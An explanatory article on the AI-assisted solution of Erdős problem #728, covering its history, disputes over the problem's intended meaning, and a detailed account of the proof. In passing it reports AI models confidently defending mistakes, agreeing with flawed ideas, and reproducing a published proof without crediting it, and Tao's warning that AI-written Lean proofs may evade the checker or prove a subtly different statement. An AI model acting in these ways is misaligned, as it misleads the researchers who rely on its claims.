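# Terence Tao's assessment of the AI solution to Erdős problem #728

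## Tao's statement and the background to it

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory about when one product of factorials divides another. (The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.) The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published the question in 1975 with three co-authors (Sothanaphan, 2026, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*). In the first week of January 2026, two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, produced a proof that answered it. Terence Tao then announced the result on the social network Mastodon.

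His announcement is the first post in a five-post Mastodon thread that he wrote between 7 and 10 January. cod1r's Hacker News submission, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, gives the address of the first post. Mastodon derives the long number in a post's address from the time of posting, and these numbers date the first post to 21:03 UTC on 7 January and the fifth to the afternoon of 10 January. A summary page, *AI Solves Erdős Problem #728* (2026), is also dated 7 January.

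The first sentence of Tao's thread makes four claims, and he hedges each of them.

- AI solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after "some feedback from an initial attempt". So the systems did not get there in one go, and somebody reacted to what they had produced first. "Autonomously" concerns the source of the mathematical ideas, since people still chose the problem and typed the prompts.
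- The solution answers the problem in its intended spirit. The hedge is that the users of a website had to reconstruct that spirit, because Erdős's own wording was faulty.
- Nobody had found the result in earlier literature, "to the best of our knowledge". People had found similar results with similar proofs.
- With this, "the application of AI tools to Erdos problems" had passed a milestone. Tao limits the milestone to one collection of problems and does not speak of mathematics as a whole.

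Tao writes that other AI systems had recently resolved Erdős problems using existing methods, but that in most of those cases someone later found a published solution. He takes #728 as a sign of a "genuine increase in capability" over the preceding months. Sothanaphan, a software engineer who rewrote the computer-checked proof in ordinary mathematical prose, calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". This goes a little further than Tao, who did not use the words "first" or "fully".

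The rest of the thread is about how quickly people can now use AI to write and rewrite the explanation of a proof, which Tao found more interesting than the solution. He describes how several people did this for #728 and considers how it might change the way mathematicians write papers.

### Tao, Erdős and the problems

Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls him "arguably the best-known mathematician alive today". He also took part in discussions on the Erdős Problems website. In November 2025 he argued there with Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, about a supposed flaw in van Doorn's solution to problem #1102. Van Doorn convinced him that there was no flaw.

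Tao's record on AI before January was mixed. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* presents him as a champion of the new tools. Yet on 15 December 2025, three weeks before the thread, Tao wrote that he doubted "artificial general intelligence" was within reach of current systems. He saw "artificial general cleverness" emerging instead, by which he meant an ability to solve many kinds of complex problems by ad hoc and fallible means. He thought this was valuable but unsatisfying, like a magic trick once one knows how it is done.

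Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, in print and in letters. He often offered a cash prize for a solution, $10 or $25 for a small problem and sometimes thousands for one he thought important or hard. The questions vary widely in importance. One of the best regarded is the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When an internal OpenAI model overturned Erdős's conjecture about it in May 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Other questions are remarks that Erdős made in passing and that hardly anyone took up. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, for its article *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that most of the problems stand alone, so a solution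 need not have broader implications. The magazine added that a solution to one of the obscure problems is rarely worth sending to a journal.

Problem #728 is one of the more obscure Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) places it among those that were "open but minor" and were solved with known methods.

### The website and the word "open"

The numbers come from erdosproblems.com, the website of Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom began a list for his own use in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He put it online with code that ChatGPT wrote for him. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. In August 2025 he added a comment function, and a community of professionals,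 students and hobbyists formed around the site. By January 2026 it listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 as solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved.

Every other problem is labelled "open". Bloom explains in a disclaimer on the site that the label gives the "current belief of the owner of this website", and that literature he does not know of may solve the problem in part or completely. Much of the trouble over AI and Erdős problems comes from this word, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that mathematicians have tried the problem and failed.

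The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write in their chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" roughly means at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Such searches can easily miss a solution, because Erdős scattered his problems over many papers and other people scattered the solutions just as widely. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it, but its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", did not identify which problem.

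The label also isn't a measure of how much effort has gone into a problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* relays Tao's caution that a problem may have stood for fifty years without anyone seriously trying to solve it.

### GPT-5.2 Pro, Lean and Aristotle

GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price used it to obtain an informal proof for #728, meaning one in the words and formulas a mathematician would use.

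An argument of this sort can read well and still be wrong. Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, could "confidently make mistakes, ardently defend them". Gowers, who contributed a chapter to their collection, found that when he gave the model a rough idea, it tended to agree that the idea worked and then fill in details that failed under scrutiny.

Lean addresses this problem. It is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians call this kind of writing formalization. Aristotle can formalize proofs. A Harmonic employee explained in the Hacker News discussion cod1r started that Aristotle can use an English proof as a guide and, if the proof is correct, has a good chance of translating it into Lean.

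Aristotle can find mistakes as well as translate proofs. According to The Decoder, the informal proof of #728 contained some minor errors, which Aristotle repaired without help. In an earlier test, Harmonic ran the system on a few chapters of a real analysis textbook that Tao had written in Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found four of the exercises to be false as written, gave a counterexample to each, and proved all the others in the batch.

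When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement in the file follows from the axioms. In a post on 12 February 2026, Tao wrote that a Lean proof, correctly used, gives "extremely high confidence", but he described two ways an AI-written one can be worthless. First, the file may add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious code to get around the check. Second, the formal statement may differ subtly from the intended question, so that the proof succeeds "on a technicality". He thought the second danger was greater when AI had written both the statement and the proof.

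This second danger had already come up in practice. On 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025), a member of the Lean users' chat, shared the news in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that Aristotle had proved problem #124 in Lean by itself, and asked whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone went crazy, somebody who cared about Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement, which seemed to have an issue, was the right one.

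A Lean check also cannot establish whether the result had already been published, or whether the ideas came from a person or a machine. Tao hedged only on matters that Lean cannot settle. He did not hedge on the proof's correctness, which the Lean file gave him little reason to doubt.

### Why people were wary

Three months earlier, OpenAI had made an announcement that sounded similar but was about something different, and it grew out of a sensible literature search. One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought problem #339 looked too approachable to still be open. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and it cited a published solution on the first query. Sawhney then teamed up with Sellke, who had gone on leave from academia to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 every "open" problem on the site and told it to look for a solution despite the label. Bubeck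 and colleagues report that it found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more.

Sellke's own post about this said the ten problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. That was accurate. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Changing "listed as open" to "unsolved" made a literature search sound like a mathematical breakthrough.

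Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had helped spread it apologised.

Bloom did find the searching impressive, with good reason. The solution to problem #1043 appeared in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that solves problem #515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Finding such solutions takes some mathematical understanding, though it is a different achievement from proving something new.

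The same collection describes a case in which it is harder to credit the model with a discovery. The researchers Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and after several bad arguments it gave them an elegant and correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years before. GPT-5's argument for the lower bound was exactly Alon's, and the model had not mentioned him. A model's correct proof may therefore be someone else's even if the model cites no source. As a partial safeguard, Bloom, Tao and others began to note on the site when language models had searched for an existing solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate". Tao's phrase "to the best of our knowledge" rests on evidence of this general kind.

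According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto posted a proof of problem #333 early on Christmas morning 2025. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, this was the first time a language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that humans had not already resolved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved #333 in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. Ten days later, he posted a proof for #728.

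## Which problem was solved: what Erdős wrote and what he meant

Problem #728 concerns three whole numbers, a, b and n. The gap, k = a + b − n, is the amount by which a and b together exceed n. The question is how large k can be if a!b! divides n!k! evenly, where the exclamation mark stands for a factorial.

When n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, the gap is 2, and 5!3! = 720 divides 6!2! = 1,440. With n = 8, a = 6 and b = 4, the gap is again 2, but 6!4! = 17,280 does not divide 8!2! = 80,640.

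"Large" here means large compared with the logarithm of n, written log n, which grows very slowly. It is about 6.9 when n is a thousand and about 13.8 when n is a million. When n is a million, a gap of 10 log n is therefore only about 138.

### The question in the 1975 paper

The question comes from the last pages of a paper by Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, in a passage they introduce as "a few random remarks". They first recall an older result of Erdős about a simpler quotient, n!/(a!b!), which lacks the factor k!. If this quotient is a whole number, the gap is at most a constant times log n. Gaps of that order do occur, because for some positive constant c, infinitely many n give a whole number with a gap of c log n.

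Two questions follow. One is whether the limit on the gap comes only from the small primes, which Bloom's site lists separately as #729. The other, stated in two short sentences, became #728. Suppose a and b are each greater than εn, where ε is a small fixed fraction, and the gap is greater than c log n. Can n!k!/(a!b!) be a whole number? The authors did not specify how big c should be, and they put no upper limit on a, b or the gap.

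### Why the printed question is too easy

If a equals n, the gap is n + b − n = b, and the condition becomes that n!b! divides n!b!, which is true for every b. With n = 1,000,000 and b = 500,000, for example, both a and b are well above a tenth of n, and the gap is half a million. Similar examples exist for every larger n, so the answer to the printed question is yes, and showing this requires no knowledge of primes. Sothanaphan notes that taking a and b very large also makes the gap huge.

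The question is also too easy if c is small. The authors had just reported that n!/(a!b!) can be a whole number with a gap of c log n for some c. Multiplying a whole number by k! gives another whole number, so the answer for any smaller c follows immediately. They also mention a family of examples in which a and b are both close to n/2, so limiting the size of a and b would not rule these out. They almost certainly did not mean to ask a question they had answered a few lines earlier.

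### Repairing it

Sothanaphan's version requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which excludes a = n. The theorem is that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, infinitely many triples a, b, n satisfy the divisibility with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Since C₁ can be arbitrarily large, this goes far beyond the small constants already known. In the proof, a and b are both very close to n/2, so they would satisfy much stricter limits.

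Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a library of mathematical conjectures written in Lean, repairs the problem differently, by keeping the 1975 lower limits on a and b and adding an upper limit on the gap, C′ log n. This has the same effect for large n. If b > εn and a + b < n + C′ log n, then a < (1 − ε)n + C′ log n, which is less than n when n is large. A note in the entry describes the version then on Bloom's site as trivial because it had no such limit on the gap.

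The second repair also makes better sense of what Erdős and his co-authors wrote. Their lower limits on a and b do not exclude the example a = n, b = n/2, but they would have a purpose if the gaps were only about c log n, as in the result just described. Then a = n would force b to be about c log n, far below εn, and the lower limit would exclude it. So Erdős and his co-authors probably had logarithmic gaps in mind and wrote "greater than" without noticing that this also allowed very large ones. The same context suggests that they were interested in large c, where the simpler quotient cannot be a whole number and any solution must rely on the extra factor k!. These inferences rest on half a page of text, but they are fairly good.

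### The proof of 4 January

When Barreto announced the first proof on 4 January, the wording on Bloom's site was still vague. It asked about "sufficiently small" C and ε, which a reader could take to mean that a proof for small C was enough.

Barreto later explained that the first argument had discarded the factor k!. Without k!, one has to show that a!b! divides n! alone, and Erdős's old result then limits the gap to a fixed constant times log n, so the argument could work only for small C. It correctly answered one reading of the website, but it did not use k!, the one thing that distinguishes #728 from the older problem, and it covered only a range where examples were already known in 1975.

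According to Sothanaphan, people on the site's discussion thread pointed out that the statement was vague and eventually agreed that Barreto had a partial result. They also identified the version they thought Erdős had intended, in which C can be as large as one likes. Barreto gave this version to GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of it the next day.

### "In the spirit of the problem"

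This is the history behind Tao's phrase "in the spirit of the problem". A solution in the spirit of a problem answers the question that an informed reader would think Erdős meant to ask, after closing any loopholes in his wording. In the Lean chat discussion that Nguyễn had started a month earlier, Joseph Myers wrote that the literal statement of a problem is sometimes much easier than the intended one, but that mathematicians can reformulate it to keep the idea and remove the easy argument.

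Google DeepMind's entry says only that the January result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". The word "appears" concerns Erdős's intentions, which are a matter of historical judgement. The evidence for such a judgement can vary considerably from one Erdős problem to another.

The evidence is good for #75, a question about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that no two joined points have the same colour. In #75, the chromatic number must be ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity. Every finite part of the graph must also contain a large independent set, meaning a set of points with no lines between them. In a stronger form of the question, the independent set must make up at least a fixed fraction of that finite part.

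*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind model answered the stronger form as the website stated it. After people repaired one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a standard extra assumption about infinite sets, the proof gave independent sets containing at least a quarter of the points. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but when the team consulted outside experts, they discovered that Erdős had left out the condition that the graph should have only ℵ₁ points. The model's graph has far more, and the proof relies on this to raise the chromatic number. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in a different 1995 paper.

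Erdős published two versions of #124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. Two problem collections he wrote alone, both from 1997, omit a condition, and without it the claim follows from a known theorem. Aristotle proved this easier version but not the 1996 one, so its result counts as partial.

Bloom accepted in the Lean chat that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". He thought Erdős might have meant the hard version both times and miswritten it, but he called this "pure speculation" and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that it had been overlooked. If so, Erdős could have meant to ask the easy question.

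Problem #1077 went wrong in another way, since a trivial counterexample settles it as worded. It comes from work by Erdős and Miklós Simonovits on balanced graphs, in which no point has more than a fixed multiple of the number of lines at any other point. *Problem #803*, an entry for a related question, says that in 1970 the two had proved a similar claim about finding balanced graphs with many lines inside larger ones. The question therefore had a serious subject behind it, but the counterexample does not by itself reveal which claim Erdős and Simonovits had in mind.

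The evidence for #728 falls between that for #75 and #124. Sothanaphan traces the problem only to the 1975 paper, so unlike #75, it has no better-worded version for comparison. But Erdős also left no other version that supports the easy reading, unlike with #124, and the surrounding text gives a clear hint of what he and his co-authors intended.

### Who decides, and when

Erdős died in 1996, so someone else has to decide what he meant. For #124, Buzzard suggested Bloom or someone at Google DeepMind who had worked on the formal version. For #728, the decision came out of an open discussion. Sothanaphan thanks eight participants, including Bloom and Tao. Two others were Barreto, whose proof was under discussion, and Boris Alexeev, who later ran Aristotle to simplify it.

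None of these people can speak for Erdős, but their judgement carries weight because they know the mathematics and gave their reasons in public, where others could object. Expertise matters because the omission in #75 went unnoticed both on the website and by the first people to check the model's answer. Feng and colleagues found that most of the technically correct answers in their project missed the intended question. Checking whether answers addressed the intended problem and whether they were already in the literature took them longer than any other part of the project.

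The participants settled the meaning of #728 after an AI system had produced a proof, which is still awkward. An AI enthusiast might argue that GPT-5.2 Pro had answered the question as written, and that people then replaced it with a harder one. A sceptic might argue that people turned a vague remark into a precise problem just after seeing what the model could do, and so may have chosen a version it could solve. The sceptic could add that people worked out the right question, which is a real part of mathematical research.

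By Sothanaphan's account, the participants agreed on the harder version before anyone had proved it, which weakens the case that they fitted the question to the model's abilities. If they had wanted to do that, they could have accepted the first proof and stopped. As for the enthusiast, the example with a = n would be just as empty if a person had offered it, and nobody would think it unfair to reject it. The problem would also count as solved under a somewhat more demanding reading of Erdős. Tao observed that the argument works for gaps up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small c, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

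So the participants seem to have corrected the question rather than changed it to suit the result. The sceptic is right, though, that people supplied the correct question, and they did so recently. Tao wrote that a version in the intended spirit had emerged "only" in "the last few months", and Sothanaphan's dates put the final step even later, in the first days of January. Erdős and his co-authors had published their question fifty years earlier, but mathematicians had had very little time to work on the version that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle solved. Tao gave this as part of the reason there was no earlier literature on it, and he repeated the point in a later post when he called the AI solution the first to address the problem explicitly.

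## How the proof works

The theorem gives infinitely many triples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂. Google DeepMind's formal statement requires only one triple for each choice of constants. In the prose version of the Lean proof, Sothanaphan rewrites the claim in terms of binomial coefficients and checks it one prime at a time.

### From factorials to binomial coefficients

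The proof considers only triples with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where m and k are whole numbers. Then a + b − n = k, so k is the gap, and for large m both a and b are very close to n/2. The claim is now that (m + k)! m! divides (2m)! k!.

The binomial coefficient C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from N, and it equals N!/(r!(N − r)!). Writing out the factorials gives

(2m)! k! / ((m + k)! m!) = C(2m, m) / C(m + k, k).

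The left side is a whole number exactly when the right side is, so the task is to find m and k for which C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

The earlier examples with n = 6 and n = 8 are the cases m = 3 and m = 4 with k = 2. For m = 3, C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20. For m = 4, C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. For m = 5, C(7, 2) = 21 divides C(10, 5) = 252.

### Counting carries

The p-adic valuation of x, written v_p(x), is the number of times the prime p occurs in the factorization of x. For example, 252 = 2² × 3² × 7, so v₃(252) = 2. A number x divides y exactly when v_p(x) ≤ v_p(y) for every prime p. So 15 = 3 × 5 does not divide 70 = 2 × 5 × 7, because v₃(15) = 1 and v₃(70) = 0.

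Ernst Kummer's theorem of 1852 gives these valuations for C(2m, m) without any factorizing. v_p(C(2m, m)) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. The digits in base p run from 0 to p − 1, the columns stand for 1, p, p² and so on, and addition works column by column as in base 10.

In base 3, the number 4 is 11 (one three and one unit). Doubling it gives 22 with no carry, so 3 does not divide 70. The number 5 is 12 in base 3. Doubling it gives 2 + 2 = 4 in the units column, which is 11 in base 3, leaving 1 and carrying 1. The next column gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is 10 in base 3, leaving 0 and carrying 1. There are two carries, so 3² divides 252.

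For k = 2 and small m, the prime 3 decides every case:

| m | C(m + 2, 2) | Factors of 3 needed | m in base 3 | Carries in m + m | C(2m, m) | Divides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | yes |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 70 | no |
| 5 | 21 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 252 | yes |
| 6 | 28 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 924 | yes |
| 7 | 36 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 3,432 | no |
| 8 | 45 | 2 | 22 | 2 | 12,870 | yes |

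The case m = 4 fails because doubling 4 in base 3 produces no carry. Doubling 7 produces one carry, but that isn't enough because m + 2 = 9 is a high power of 3 for so small a number. The proof has to avoid both too few carries and too high a prime power.

Carl Pomerance of Dartmouth College, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015), derives Kummer's theorem from Legendre's formula,

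v_p(m!) = ⌊m/p⌋ + ⌊m/p²⌋ + ⌊m/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The formula holds because each multiple of p up to m contributes one factor of p, each multiple of p² contributes one more, and so on. It follows that v_p(C(2m, m)) is the sum of the terms ⌊2m/pʲ⌋ − 2⌊m/pʲ⌋ for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Such a term is 1 if the last j digits of m, read as a number, come to at least half of pʲ, and otherwise it is 0. Doubling those digits overflows into the next column in exactly the same circumstances, so the sum counts the carries.

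### What the factor k! does

The other binomial coefficient is the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. The product contains many small primes, roughly k/(p − 1) factors of each small p. But k! contains about the same number, and most of them cancel. To make this exact, let V be the largest of the valuations v_p(m + 1), …, v_p(m + k). Then

v_p((m + 1)…(m + k)) ≤ v_p(k!) + V.

To see why, we can set aside a number divisible by the highest power of p. At most ⌊k/pʲ⌋ of the remaining numbers are multiples of pʲ, and ⌊k/pʲ⌋ is also the number of multiples of pʲ among 1, 2, …, k. Summing over j shows that the remaining numbers contain at most v_p(k!) factors of p in total, and the number set aside contains V.

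Dividing by k! leaves v_p(C(m + k, k)) ≤ V. The theorem therefore follows if, for every prime p,

V ≤ the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p.

For m = 1,000 and k = 10, the ten numbers from 1,001 to 1,010 have nine factors of 2 in total, and 10! has eight, so C(1010, 10) has only one. Doubling a number in base 2 produces one carry for each digit 1. Since 1,000 is 1111101000 in base 2, there are six carries, and only one is needed. The other primes also have enough carries, so a = 1,010, b = 1,000, n = 2,000 is a solution with a gap of 10. Without k!, the nine factors of 2 would exceed the six carries and the example would fail.

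This also explains why discarding k!, as the proof of 4 January did, limits k so severely. In this family of examples, the whole product (m + 1)…(m + k) would then have to divide C(2m, m). The product has at least about k factors of 2, while about half the binary digits of a typical m are 1s, which gives roughly 0.72 log m carries. Pomerance (2026), in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, proves that the product does divide C(2m, m) for almost all m when k ≤ η log m, for any fixed η below 1/log 4 ≈ 0.721. ("Almost all" means that the exceptions make up a vanishing share of the numbers up to x as x grows.) Sothanaphan shows that the divisibility fails for almost all m when the constant is above 1/log 4, a limit that keeping k! removes.

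### Primes above 2k

If p is greater than 2k, the required inequality holds for every m. Suppose that p^J divides m + i, for some i between 1 and k. Then m is i less than a multiple of p^J, so its last digit in base p is p − i, and the J − 1 digits before that are all p − 1. For example, 47 is two less than 49 = 7² and is written 65 in base 7. Since i ≤ k < p/2, each of these J digits is greater than p/2, so doubling it causes a carry. There are therefore at least J carries, as many as the inequality requires.

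When k = 1, the same argument works for every prime, because the last J digits of m are then all p − 1. So m + 1 always divides C(2m, m). The quotients are the Catalan numbers, which appear in many counting problems.

### Primes up to 2k

The inequality can fail for smaller primes, as it does for p = 3 when m is 4 or 7, but the proof shows that it rarely fails when m is large. The proof fixes a constant c between C₁ and C₂, takes a large number M, sets k = ⌊c log M⌋, and considers all values of m from M to 2M.

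The proof counts carries using the last L digits of m in base p, where L = ⌊0.9 log M / log p⌋, or roughly nine-tenths of the digits. A digit is called large if it is at least p/2. Every large digit produces a carry, so m has at least as many carries as large digits. It may have more, because a carry can cause another in the next column. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3 and has only one large digit, but it produces two carries.

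As m runs through the range, its digits behave almost exactly like independent coin tosses. The chance θ that a digit is large is 1/2 for p = 2 and (p − 1)/(2p) for an odd prime, so it is never below 1/3. On average there are μ = θL large digits. By the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound in probability,

Pr(at most μ/2 large digits) ≤ e^(−μ/8).

The proof leaves out a tenth of the digits so that p^L is at most M^0.9. The last L digits run through all their possible values once in every p^L consecutive numbers, so the range from M to 2M contains many complete cycles, and the incomplete ones at the ends hardly affect the count.

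High prime powers need a separate estimate. Let J be the largest exponent for which p^J ≤ k. Any k consecutive numbers include a multiple of p^J, so V is at least J. The proof requires V < J + t, where t is 10 log log M, rounded up. For each i, p^(J+t) divides m + i only if m leaves one particular remainder on division by p^(J+t). There are k possible values of i, so the share of m for which this happens for some i is at most about k/p^(J+t), which is less than p^(1−t).

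A value of m that has neither fault satisfies

V < J + t ≤ μ/2 ≤ number of carries.

The middle inequality needs M to be large. As p ≤ 2c log M and θ ≥ 1/3, μ/2 is at least

(1/6) × (0.9 log M / log(2c log M) − 1),

which grows like log M / log log M. J + t grows no faster than log log M, so it eventually falls far behind.

### One value of m for all the primes

The same m has to work for every prime up to 2k. The proof gets this from the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances of each failure. There are at most 2k primes to consider. If μ* is the smallest μ among them, the share of m that fail for at least one prime is at most about

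2k e^(−μ*/8) + 2k × 2^(1−t).

Since k grows only like log M, both terms tend to zero as M increases. So for every large M, almost every m between M and 2M is good. The logarithm of n = 2m differs from log M by at most log 4, so k/log n tends to c, which lies between C₁ and C₂. Increasing M therefore gives infinitely many solutions, although the argument does not construct any particular one.

With c = 1 and M = 10^10,000, for instance, k is 23,025 and the primes to check run up to 46,050. For p = 2, a good m has at least about 7,500 carries, and none of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is divisible by 2^115. For the largest primes, it has at least about 480 carries, and the exponent is at most 100. The proof bounds the share of bad m at less than one in 10^25. With M = 10^1,000, however, the proof guarantees only about 61 carries for the largest primes and allows exponents up to 77, so the estimates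 are too crude to establish anything. The example with m = 1,000 shows that solutions exist for much smaller m than the proof can guarantee.

The union bound requires no knowledge of how the digits of m in one base are related to its digits in another, which mathematicians know little about. Ronald Graham, who co-wrote the 1975 paper, offered $1,000 for settling whether C(2n, n) has no factor in common with 105 = 3 × 5 × 7 for infinitely many n. By Kummer's theorem, such an n produces no carries in base 3, 5 or 7. Erdős and colleagues proved that any two odd primes can be avoided in this way infinitely often, but in 2015 Pomerance still described the question about three primes as unsolved. The union bound doesn't help with Graham's problem because it works by adding up chances of failure, and almost every n fails. Problem #728 is much easier in this respect because an ordinary m works.

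### Which steps are standard

Most of the proof consists of standard tools. Kummer's theorem was already in Lean's mathematical library, so Aristotle's file simply cites it. The file proves its own version of the Chernoff inequality, but that is textbook material too. Li (2026) lists Kummer's theorem and digit counting among the "classical" parts of the argument in *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 Under Dyadic Regularity*, which concerns a neighbouring problem.

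Pomerance's 2015 article already contains the division into primes above and below 2k, the argument for the large ones and the comparison with coin tosses. The choice of a, b and n also matches the 1975 paper's examples with a and b close to n/2. Erdős and colleagues note there that (2n)!/(n!(n + c log n)!) is a whole number for almost all n, evidently with a small c, and they call the proofs of this and similar results "fairly simple".

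The steps most specific to #728 are letting k grow like any multiple of log m and using the inequality showing that k! cancels most of the product. That inequality takes only a few lines to prove. When participants in the site's discussion asked Pomerance about the problem, he proposed extending his earlier argument with an identical lemma.

### How far the method reaches

The argument also works for k much larger than log n, up to the limit of exp(c√(log n)) that Tao observed, which comes from the union bound. If k = e^u, there are at most about 2e^u primes to check, and m has about (log M)/u digits in the base of the largest of them. The chance of too few carries is therefore about e^(−δ(log M)/u), for some fixed δ > 0. The union bound multiplies this by the number of primes, and the result stays small as long as u < δ(log M)/u, or equivalently u < √(δ log M), which gives the square root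 in the limit. The proof must also handle higher prime powers, with t of order √(log M), but there are enough carries for that.

This is a large improvement because exp(c√(log n)) eventually exceeds every fixed power of log n, although it remains smaller than any fixed positive power of n. When n is about 10^10,000 and c = 0.8, exp(c√(log n)) is about 10^52, while log n is about 23,000.

Pomerance's 2026 note shows that, for almost all m, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)). He remarks that any constant below √(log 2) ≈ 0.833 could replace 0.8. Sothanaphan obtained the same range with help from ChatGPT, by counting all the carries instead of only the large digits. In base 3, about half of all columns produce a carry, although only a third of digits are large.

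The constant √(log 2) marks the point at which some primes are likely to produce no carries at all. Each column has about an even chance of a carry, so a prime near exp(c√(log m)), in whose base m has about √(log m)/c digits, produces none with probability about

exp(−(log 2 / c)√(log m)).

There are roughly exp(c√(log m)) primes of that size. The expected number without a carry therefore starts to grow once c exceeds (log 2)/c, which happens when c > √(log 2). In January this was only a heuristic argument. In June, Li published a theorem, also checked in Lean, that for almost all n, the logarithm of the smallest whole number that does not divide C(2n, n) is √((log 2)(log n)) plus much smaller terms.

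Li's theorem implies that the constant cannot be improved for almost all m if the divisibility is to hold for every k up to the limit. The smallest non-divisor of C(2m, m) is usually a prime p. If m leaves a nonzero remainder r on division by p, then for k = p − r, m + k is a multiple of p but k! is not, so p divides C(m + k, k) but not C(2m, m). Larger gaps may still be possible for unusual values of m, or for particular values of k.

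### Problems #729 and #401

The argument also gives more carries than #728 needs. Sothanaphan states this as a general theorem. There are fixed constants c₁, c₂ > 0 such that, for almost all m, all k up to exp(c₁√(log m)) and all primes p ≤ 2k,

v_p(C(2m, m)) − v_p(C(m + k, k)) ≥ c₂ log m / log p.

For p > 2k the difference is non-negative, which is all that #728 requires at any prime. The surplus at the smaller primes makes it possible to solve two other Erdős problems with the same triples.

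Problem #729 asks whether ignoring the small primes removes Erdős's limit on the gap for the simpler quotient n!/(a!b!). Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #729*, a copy of the entry on Bloom's site, derives that limit from the prime 2 alone. The factorial n! contains n factors of 2, up to an error of order log n, so if a!b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most that order. Precisely, #729 asks whether, for any constant C, infinitely many triples have a gap above C log n and a quotient whose denominator, in lowest terms, contains only primes below a bound that depends on C.

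The limit on the gap in Erdős's older result comes only from the small primes, as he and his co-authors had suspected. Leaving out k! removes at most k/(p − 1) factors of p. With k about c log m, this bound is about c log m/(p − 1), and the surplus is at least c₂ log m/log p. Since p − 1 grows much faster than log p, the surplus covers the loss for every prime above some threshold that depends only on c. Primes above 2k cause no loss, because k! does not contain them.

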